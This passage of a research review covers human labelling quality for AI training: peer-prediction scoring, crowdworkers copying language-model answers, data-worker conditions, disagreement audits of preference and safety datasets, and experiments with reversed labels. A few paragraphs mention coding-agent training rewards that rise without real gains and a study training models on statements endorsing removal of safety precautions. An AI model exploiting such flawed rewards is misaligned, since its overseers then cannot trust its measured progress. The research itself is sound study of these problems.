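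The subtraction removes the reward for always saying "safe". It also makes rushing less worthwhile, since a labeller earns about 15 points from three hasty labels in the time it takes to earn 20 from one careful label.

The fourth row shows a limit that no formula of this type can fully remove. Kong and Schoenebeck proved for a large class of methods that honest labellers can never earn strictly more than labellers who all agree to swap the labels around. This matters little in practice, because a developer would soon notice that every harmless text was marked "unsafe".

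The problem in the last row is more serious. Labellers who all use the same shortcut agree with each other more than honest labellers do, so the method pays them more. The shortcut could be a language model, or a habit such as flagging every text that contains a swear word. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models, has the same gap. Its theorems cover one participant who deceives alone, but not groups that collude.

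Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to score workers when some may have copied a language model's answers. The developer also gets labels from a language model, then measures how much two workers agree beyond what the model's label would explain. Among texts the model labels safe, everyone who copied it answers "safe", so their answers carry no further information about each other and they score zero. Honest workers score points when they notice the same mistakes by the model. Zhang and colleagues report that the method works on real crowdsourcing data. It should work less well if the workers used a different model from the developer's.

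Peer prediction can also underpay honest people with unusual views. If one labeller finds a joke harmful for reasons that few others share, their answers do little to predict anyone else's, so they are paid much like the hasty labeller in the second row.

### Labellers who use a language model

Copying from language models became a practical problem soon after ChatGPT was released. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that MTurk workers had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries they wrote of medical research abstracts. The estimate was based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to tell human summaries from model-written ones. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested measures against this, such as blocking copy and paste or showing the text as an image. These reduced the use of models but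 did not end it.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use in a short survey about privacy and drones, which they ran on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted at least as many times as there were written questions, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, although all participants had approval ratings above 98%. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related IP addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

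Blocking copy and paste on MTurk made the survey worse in other ways. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of people still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Politely asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where they then detected no AI use. Doubling the survey's length there made no significant difference.

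There is no ground truth to check these figures against, and people who type out a model's answer by hand would go undetected. The figures also concern written answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a text is unsafe and then clicks "unsafe" leaves much less of a trace, so the share of copied labels could be higher or lower than the share of copied sentences.

Developers lack reliable signs that workers have copied answers from a model. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers.

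Most of the 44 researchers relied on an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work to identify suspect answers. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than other people, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference could be due to chance. About 57% of the 44 removed the suspect answers, and 14% kept them with no special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

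Copied labels do the most damage when developers use them to check a model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes/no items, human labellers are right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model and the labellers will agree on 74% of the items. If the labellers copy 30% of their labels from the model, agreement rises to 82%, and the model appears to have improved.

Copying answers from a model also makes majority voting ineffective, because five people who ask the same model are effectively giving one opinion. It removes the main benefit Shi and colleagues found in human labels, that people's mistakes differ from a model's.

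### What data workers report

Many people who label data for AI companies work for contractors rather than on open marketplaces like MTurk. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes their conditions in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a union for workers at Google's parent company, wrote the report with the advocacy group TechEquity and released it that September. It is based on a survey of 160 data workers, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour, and interviews with 15 of them.

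Time limits put the most direct pressure on the workers' judgement. Employers set an average estimated time per task for 69% of them, and more than half of this group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on every week because the time was too short.

Workers in the interviews said they might lose pay if they exceeded a task's time limit. One gave the example of being allowed five minutes to check a three-hour video for rule violations. If they took ten minutes, they would be paid for only five, which would cut a $14 hourly wage to $7. Another described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone still working on them. These rules turn an hourly wage into pay per item and reward haste in the same way as in the worked example.

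Only 14% of the workers said their employer had clearly stated what they had to do to stay in good standing. About 31% had been suspended, most of them without pay. Some said nobody explained why their work had been rejected. Fear of rejection may make workers more careful, as in Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, but they can't correct mistakes they aren't told about.

Of the workers surveyed, 15% called their training highly effective and 36% said it was not effective. Nearly half said that, at least several times a week, they were given tasks they hadn't been trained for. One worker said they had to reach 97% accuracy under written guidelines that did not cover many of the answers they had to rate. Another guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. These complaints fit Beck and colleagues' finding that people catch typing errors far more often than violations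 of a rule they haven't understood.

The survey can't show how many labels were wrong, because nobody compared the workers' labels with gold labels or with labels from people who had more time. The union and TechEquity shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The percentages may therefore not hold for data workers in general.

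WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on a survey of more than 5,000 data workers in Europe, which the researchers offered as a small job on the platforms where those people work. This method reaches labellers who don't follow a union, but the sample, though larger, still includes only those who chose to take the job. Many respondents were highly educated, so a general lack of schooling is an unlikely cause of bad labels.

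An employer could measure the effect of time pressure directly by giving random groups of labellers different time limits and comparing their mistakes on hidden test items. Ho and colleagues' experiment used the same design but varied pay instead of time limits.

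## Audits of disagreement in preference and safety datasets

Researchers audit the labels in datasets that developers use to find out how much labellers disagree. They pick out items that people labelled differently, or that one person labelled differently on two occasions, and try to explain each difference. They may read the items and sort them by the cause of the disagreement, or fit a small model to each labeller's choices and compare the models.

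Auditing disagreement requires every individual label, and few public datasets include them. Researchers could audit two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, only because their individual labels were released. The first public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who studied that version would have overestimated how much the labellers agreed.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

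Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | The task is to judge only the chatbot's reply, but a labeller marks it unsafe because the user's message was hateful | Train labellers and check their work |
| Unclear rules | A policy bans "offensive language" but doesn't cover quoting it in a lesson | Rewrite the policy |
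| Different values | Two people read the policy the same way but differ on how firmly a chatbot should reject a false claim | Decide how to take account of both views |

The wrong remedy for disagreement can make matters worse. Retraining labellers who hold a minority view may only teach them to hide it. If a rule is unclear, collecting more votes only shows which interpretation of the rule is more popular.

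Disagreement caused by unclear rules is hard to tell apart from disagreement caused by different values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for answers encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies that policy has to choose between people's different ideas of freedom and equality.

Giving people the same item twice can help identify mistakes. Somebody who clicked the wrong button will probably give a different label the second time, while somebody with an unusual view will give the same label again. But repeats don't reveal whether two people are interpreting the same word differently, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. To discover this,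 a developer has to ask labellers what they understood or look for patterns across many of their labels.

### Pairs that divide labellers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed audit of preference labels, covering the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, choosing one answer or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

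A pair counted as divided if labellers preferred different answers, unless everyone had chosen a tie or had only a slight preference. Of the pairs in MultiPref, 39% were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2 and about 31% overall. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeller who significantly preferred it, which is hard to explain by indifference.

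The researchers read 100 pairs that had divided annotators in each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, with an agreement (kappa) of just under 0.6. The table shows the main causes. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| What divided the labellers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
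|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request that the answers interpreted differently | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the answer was | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded in different ways | 20% | 0% |

With samples this small, a share of about 40% could be off by roughly ten percentage points. The researchers also inferred the causes from their own reading of each pair, which would not distinguish a labeller who chose the shorter answer at random from one who dislikes long answers.

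The audit's "errors" category (14% and 24%) covers mistakes in the models' answers, such as invented facts. None of its ten categories covers a labeller who misread the instructions or wasn't paying attention. Later papers still often cite the audit as evidence that labellers' mistakes explain only a small part of the disagreement. For example, Xu and colleagues write in their position paper on human label variation that fewer than 25% of the divided cases should count as pure annotation error.

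These figures must include some labeller mistakes. When an answer contains a false statement, one labeller may miss it, which is a mistake, while another may notice it but care more about the rest of the answer, which is a difference of values. The audit is good evidence that most divided pairs gave labellers a real reason to disagree, but it doesn't measure how often they were careless.

### Scores that change for the same person

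Ghafouri and colleagues examined how consistently each person judges models' answers. They used PRISM, whose labellers score answers on a 100-point scale, and searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. The median labeller gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar-prompt pairs.

Scores for similar prompts can reasonably differ, because the prompts are not identical and the answers may differ too. Someone who asks for a poem about winter and later for one about spring may get a good poem and then a bad one, and should score them differently. The researchers found 136 conflicting pairs, but only 44 had the same prompt, answer and model. In the other 92, the change in score may have been justified.

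The rate is also much lower when every pair counts equally, since the 136 conflicts make up 19.9% of the 683 pairs. Both figures can be right if a few people had many similar pairs and scored them consistently. Suppose two people have two pairs each and a third has 20, and each person conflicts on one pair. The median person has a conflict rate of 50%, but the rate over all 24 pairs is 12.5%.

The 19.9% is harder to reconcile with the paper's average gap of 23.7 points over all the pairs. If four fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to average almost 60, yet the 44 identical cases averaged 35. The audit shows that scores for similar material often differ widely, but the 56.4% is too uncertain to use as an error rate.

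The 44 identical cases are the clearest evidence. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores conflicted, these numbers show the kinds of inconsistency but not how common it is.

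A second dataset, PluriHarms, allowed a test of how wording affects ratings. About 100 people had rated how harmful each prompt in a set was, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are weak evidence for a general rate, but the prompts in each pair differed only in wording.

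### Noise rates from 1% to 48%

Researchers who treat wrong preference labels as noise usually want one number for each dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, produced such estimates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
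| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People (votes on Reddit comments) | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for suspicious labels without any new human judgements. Its basic method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
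2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the classifier gives it on items that carry it.
3. Flag an item if the classifier gives some other label a probability at least as high as that label's average.

Suppose a classifier gives items labelled "good" an average probability of 0.8 for "good". If it gives an item labelled "bad" a probability of 0.85 for "good", the program flags that item. The noise rate is the share of items flagged. It can be high because labels are wrong, but also because the classifier is weak or the question is a matter of taste.

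The datasets also differ in what their labels record. The three with low rates contain ratings of single answers, which Pan and colleagues split into high and low at the median. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. Pan and colleagues' method judges answers one at a time, and they count 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, about twice its roughly 161,000 training pairs, so they seem to have separated the pairs. An answer that beat a terrible one would then be labelled good, and a better answer that lost to an excellent one would be labelled bad. No classifier can predict such labels well, even when the labellers made no mistakes. If the classifier did no better than chance, the program would flag about half the items, which is close to the result for SHP.

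A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are right, either. If a model always rates longer answers higher, its labels are easy to predict, so the program will rarely flag them. This may partly explain why UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, looks so much cleaner than HH-RLHF.

Other estimates for HH-RLHF depend just as much on the method. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that estimated noise at about 20–30% in HH-RLHF and 20–40% in open preference datasets generally. Wu's 50 participants disagreed with 44% of the HH-RLHF labels on the pairs they saw. But disagreement between a new labeller and an old one doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether either is.

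Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest a more direct estimate, in which experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. For a dataset of 12,000 pairs, that means 600 new judgements. This method avoids having a classifier evaluate the data it was trained on, but it still counts every difference from the new labels as noise.

### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Safety datasets usually have three to five labels per item, too few to tell a lone mistake from a minority view. Google researchers built DICES to avoid this problem and describe it in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Its smaller version, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 US labellers judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The researchers balanced the group by gender, ethnicity and age as far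 as they could.

Each labeller answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant that the labeller had rated the conversation unsafe. Under this rule, a labeller who accidentally answered "yes" to 2% of the questions would rate about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 labellers for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They judged speed against the median of 120 seconds per conversation. These checks catch people who click through without reading, but someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe might also fail the same-label check. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from mistakes, poor task design and bad items.

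Safety experts at Google also labelled the conversations. One expert gave a label and a group of five checked it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse was true.

A majority of about 100 people is very stable, so scattered mistakes can't produce a gap of that size. The experts, who write the guidelines that labellers follow, may have noticed violations that most people missed, or they may apply a stricter standard than the public would. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so a developer has to read the conversations to tell which it was.

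### Rules learned from each labeller

Oesterling and colleagues built concept-based models of individual labellers in DICES-350. Each model is a list of readable rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". The researchers built another model from the expert labels and looked for rules that were in a labeller's model but not in the experts' model.

The first test of the idea used labellers whose views were known in advance. GPT-4o was told to label a set of texts twice, once as if weapons were harmless and once as if drugs were. As expected, the first set of labels produced rules about drugs and the second produced rules about weapons.

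On the human labels they found three patterns:

- Some labellers marked a reply unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot had responded well. They were judging the wrong thing, which is a mistake in doing the task.
- Some marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't say whether that was good enough.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear about this too.

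In the examples of each pattern, the labeller had labelled a reply unsafe and the experts had labelled it safe. When the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts, it was usually more lenient. These rules therefore help to explain why a minority was stricter than the experts, but not why the majority was more lenient on 30% of the conversations.

To look for differences in values, the researchers took the majority label within each demographic group and compared the groups' rules. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial labellers tended to call this unsafe, while older labellers were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, college-educated labellers objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could pass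 for medical advice, but labellers with less formal education did not.

Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education causes these views, and they warn against using group results to predict what any one person thinks. Even though their 43,050 labels include those from the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, they had only 36 Millennials and 31 older labellers, so a few votes can change a group's majority. The models identify which content people treat differently, but not why.

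The researchers suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's model so that it also flags what those groups find harmful. But the added rules can only make the model rate a text as more unsafe. The model would become stricter with each group added, and a group that thought the majority flagged too much would have no way to make it flag less.

### People against machine-made safety labels

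An audit can check model-generated labels by asking people whether they agree. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark of 51,000 items in 13 language settings, based on rules taken from AI regulations. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each item broke a given rule, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four agreed.

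They then hired people who spoke each language and gave them the same rules. In each language, ten people judged each of 20 items from each of four types:

| Type of item | Share of individual human judgements that matched the machine label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests disguised as professional ones | 82.8% |
| The same, with an added attempt to fool a filter | 82.8% |
| Answers close to the line between safe and unsafe | 72.6% |
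| Average | 81.6% |

For the borderline answers, the researchers also compared the machine label with the majority judgement of the ten people. The two matched on 82.7% of answers, with five–five splits counted as mismatches. If the individual mismatches had been random, the majority would have matched on about 89%. People therefore repeatedly disagreed with the machine label on some of the same answers, either because the models mislabelled them or because people read the rule differently.

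The 81.6% probably overstates how well such labels would do on unfiltered data, because the researchers had removed the items on which the models disagreed most. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers from BeaverTails, any two models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the answers.

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned disagreement between safety models into a five-level scale instead of discarding it. Their dataset has 1.5 million items, each containing an image and in most cases a request or an answer about it. Three models judged each request and answer, and the researchers assigned each possible combination of verdicts to a level. The models all agree at the two ends, "safe core" and "unsafe core", and differ on the three levels in between.

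Three people then compared pairs of items and said which was riskier, or that they were about equal:

| Distance between the two items | People chose the item at the higher level | Tie | People chose the item at the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

Agreement falls as the levels get closer, partly because of ties. Excluding ties, people confirmed the order for about 80% of pairs one level apart and 93% of pairs further apart. They called two items from the same level equally risky 67.6% of the time. Disagreement between models therefore gives some indication of how borderline an item is.

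It doesn't measure only that, because one of the three models reads only text and can't see the image. If a harmless-sounding request comes with a picture of a bomb, that model may call it safe while the others call it unsafe, which puts the item in the middle of the scale. By the division above, this disagreement comes from a mistake in doing the task rather than a difficult case.

### What a majority vote hides

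*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A vote that selects one date leaves out the history behind the other.

Suppose three labellers compare two answers to a question about Malaysia, one giving 1957 and the other 1963, and two of them choose 1957. The third may have clicked the wrong button. They may have taken "Malaysia" to mean the present federation, since the question doesn't specify. Or they may come from Sabah and feel that 1957 is the wrong date for the country because it leaves out their state. The dataset stores "1957 is better" in all three cases.

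A developer who sees only that label can't tell whether to check the labeller's work, rewrite the question or keep both answers. The developer also can't tell whether an answer giving both dates would have satisfied everyone.

Chua and colleagues tested how often more than one answer is acceptable. They had 20 Malaysians judge three AI answers to each of 107 questions on sensitive local topics. Three people judged the answers to each question, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. A rule that keeps one winner would have dropped the other acceptable answers.

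The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more would have passed on about 80% of the questions. The figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that the extra answers represent distinct points of view. The written reasons are better evidence of distinct points of view, because some participants defended a losing answer on local, practical or cultural grounds.

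### Noise or information

Some disagreement is clearly worthless, which is the first reason to remove it by voting. Differences in values can't explain why one person would score the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. To make the practical argument for voting, Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a reward model and tracked how well it fitted each pair over time. Most pairs were easy to fit, but some had labels that kept contradicting the model's predictions, and on others its predictions stayed near chance. People who inspected this last group found many of the pairs hard to judge.

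They then trained reward models on different parts of HH-RLHF, used each one to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers. On requests for help, the language model from the easy pairs won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the one from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. The gap was larger on harmlessness, where the model from the easy pairs won 64.3% and the one from the full dataset won 40.3%. If disagreement were mainly valuable information, removing the difficult pairs should have made the results worse.

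It may have had a downside that this test can't detect, because a single AI judge picked the winners. An answer that suits a minority of users gets no credit unless the judge prefers it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges pick a winner about as often when people are divided as when they agree. In MultiPref, a widely used judging method named a winner on 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed.

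They also examined the prompts that seemed most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses AI judges. Where labellers would probably split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Models that asked the user to clarify an unclear request lost five of six comparisons. A model will therefore score lower for following a developer's policy of asking before guessing.

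Supporters of keeping disagreement can also cite a study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which tested whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers reveals which pairs divide people. For ordinary reward models, the gap was slightly worse than guessing, even when the researchers trained the models on every individual label instead of only the majority's. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did better. On MultiPref, it ranked a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted people's choices as accurately as the ordinary model.

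Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve human variation as an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model. They want developers to include every labeller's judgement in datasets, recruit labellers who reflect the people a system will affect, and describe who those labellers were. They accept that this costs more and that telling real variation from mistakes remains a practical problem.

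Ghafouri and colleagues argue that settling disagreements by vote and preserving every view both wrongly assume that a label always records a preference, when annotators sometimes have none. Fitting a model to each person's tastes makes little sense if the person would answer differently tomorrow. They recommend testing for consistency first, for example with a small set of repeated items, and then dropping or down-weighting the labels that fail. They admit that nobody has yet shown that this produces better reward models.

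Data from PluriHarms suggest that filtering out inconsistent labellers is not neutral. The less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as proof that inconsistency biases the results. But the scale may produce some of the link between consistency and high ratings, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter would partly select for strict labellers and remove the views of more lenient ones along with the noise.

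Even when labellers disagree about a text, a filter has to block it or let it through. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A developer can do the same with a dataset by training on the majority label and storing each person's label beside it. This requires no extra labelling if several people have already labelled every item, and anyone who doubts the majority can check who disagreed and on which items.

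## Training experiments with wrong labels

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong or disputed, but not how much they harm a model. To measure the harm, researchers reverse a known share of a dataset's labels, train a model on the altered dataset, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. If the two models differ by more than repeated training runs normally do, the reversed labels are the likely cause.

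The weakness of this design is that the original labels also contain an unknown number of mistakes, so researchers know what share of labels they reversed but not the total share that is wrong. If 15% are already wrong and researchers reverse a random 10% of all labels, the share of wrong labels rises to 22% rather than 25%, because some reversals correct a mistake.

### Scores shrink but rankings survive

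Wu, whose participants rarely noticed swapped choices, also trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. He tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. He used two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and trained each several times at each percentage of reversed labels.

The average gap in score between the preferred and the rejected answer halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as the labellers had, fell much more slowly. For the smaller model:

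| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At 50%, the labels carry no information and the model can only guess, so 17.4 points is everything it had learned.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. Suppose 90% of labellers would prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 points. If 20% of labels are reversed at random, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the score gap shrinks to 1.05. A still wins most comparisons, so the model ranks it first. With unlimited data, the order would not change at any rate of random reversal below 50%, but when data is limited, some close pairs end up in the wrong order by chance.

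A loss of 0.9 points would not alarm most developers. Wu used a statistical test to compare a model trained on partly reversed labels with a clean model on the same pairs. The test detected the damage 64% of the time when 10% of the labels were reversed, and every time when 20% were. A developer who has only the flawed labels cannot run this test, because it requires a clean model.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

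A halved gap doesn't by itself make a reward model worse, since doubling every score would restore it. Wu therefore tested how well the flawed models chose answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from sets ranging from one answer to all 64. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, treating its scores as correct.

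Answers picked by the model trained on the original labels scored 0.335 points higher than an answer taken without selection. This gain shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and it vanished at 50%. But every flawed model gave its own picks higher scores as the sets of answers grew, including the model that had learned nothing. This happens because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight, whatever the numbers measure. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

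The test may overstate the clean model's advantage because the judge was trained on HH-RLHF's imperfect labels and the clean model was in effect scoring its own choices. Wu also did not train a language model on the flawed scores.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning for programming, where automatic tests act as the labels by accepting or rejecting a model's fix. The dataset that produced the highest reward during training gave no average gain over the unfiltered data on new tasks. Flawed tests affect the reward as well as the training, so the reward can't be used to tell which set of tests is better.

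### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, and the resulting model ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and the resulting model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, close to the 44% for a model trained on pure noise.

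Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is incomplete, because under the usual training formula a reversed clear pair causes a larger update to the scores than a reversed close one. The test is also harsher than real labelling, because Wu reversed every close pair, whereas people who can't tell two answers apart should still pick the better one about half the time. The result does suggest that an average error rate is a poor guide to how much wrong labels harm the model, since real mistakes are also likely to concentrate on close pairs.

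Randomly reversing labels does more harm when the model's internal representations of the two sides of a preference are close together. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained models on statements that express or reject a particular attitude and reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels. When the attitude was a willingness to make "acausal trades", a notion from decision theory, the representations were far apart and accuracy held up well as the error rate rose. When it was a desire to remove safety precautions, they were closer together and accuracy began to fall at a much lower error rate. Both attitudes were easier to separate, and accuracy was more robust to errors, in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions than in the base version.

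### Why some results look milder

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 25% of the labels random, the average score on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better answer, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. The two studies measured different things and damaged the labels differently, so this drop is not directly comparable with the halved gap, though it sounds much milder.

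Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). They replaced some labels with random draws from the seven levels, and a random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of labels therefore reverses about 11% of all labels and turns about 4% into ties, while the rest still favour the right answer.

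| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | Safety items | Reasoning items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
| 25% | about 11% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | about 21% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | about 32% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| All | about 43% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

This model lost 3.9 points of accuracy with about 11% of preferences reversed, while Wu's lost 0.9 points at 10%. A likely reason for the difference is that Wu's test labels come from the same noisy source as his training labels. If 15% of test labels are wrong at random, a true loss of 10 points is measured as 7.

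The measured effect of wrong labels can depend even more on the training data than on the test. Zhang, Jing and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in two training sets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Scores fell from 66.5% to 65.8% with HH-RLHF and from 83.9% to 69.4% with Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset. A model trained on good labels has more accuracy to lose, so a small drop after adding errors may only mean that the data was poor to begin with.

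Safety items held up better than reasoning items until three quarters of the labels were random. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal, which fits Im and Li's result. The scores for single categories are unsteady. The reasoning score rose from 0.619 to 0.724 as the labels got worse, so a difference of a few points between two categories may be due to chance.

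Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels up or down by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the average was 0.846, no worse than with the original labels. A one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference.

### Random errors cancel and patterned errors do not

Suppose 100 training pairs each compare a detailed, correct answer with a vague one, and 20 labels are wrong at random. The labels still favour the correct answer by 80 to 20, so the model learns to prefer it. Now suppose the 20 wrong labels all fall on the 25 pairs where the correct answer is longer. The share of wrong labels is the same, but on those pairs the labels favour the wrong answer by 20 to 5. The model can fit the labels better by learning to prefer the shorter answer when the two differ in length, and more labels with the same pattern of errors would strengthen that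 preference.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They reversed labels in HH-RLHF either at random or based on answer length, to make shorter answers look better. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the answer people had preferred.

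| Labels reversed | Random | Depending on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels by length hurt performance more than reversing 40% at random. The figures vary by a point or two, but the gap between the two methods is far larger than that when 10% or 20% of the labels are reversed.

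Random errors can also push a model towards simple patterns, because they weaken the other patterns it could learn. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 in Wu's model trained on clean labels, and 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed. When half the labels were reversed, so that the model could learn nothing from them, it still tended to rank longer answers higher.

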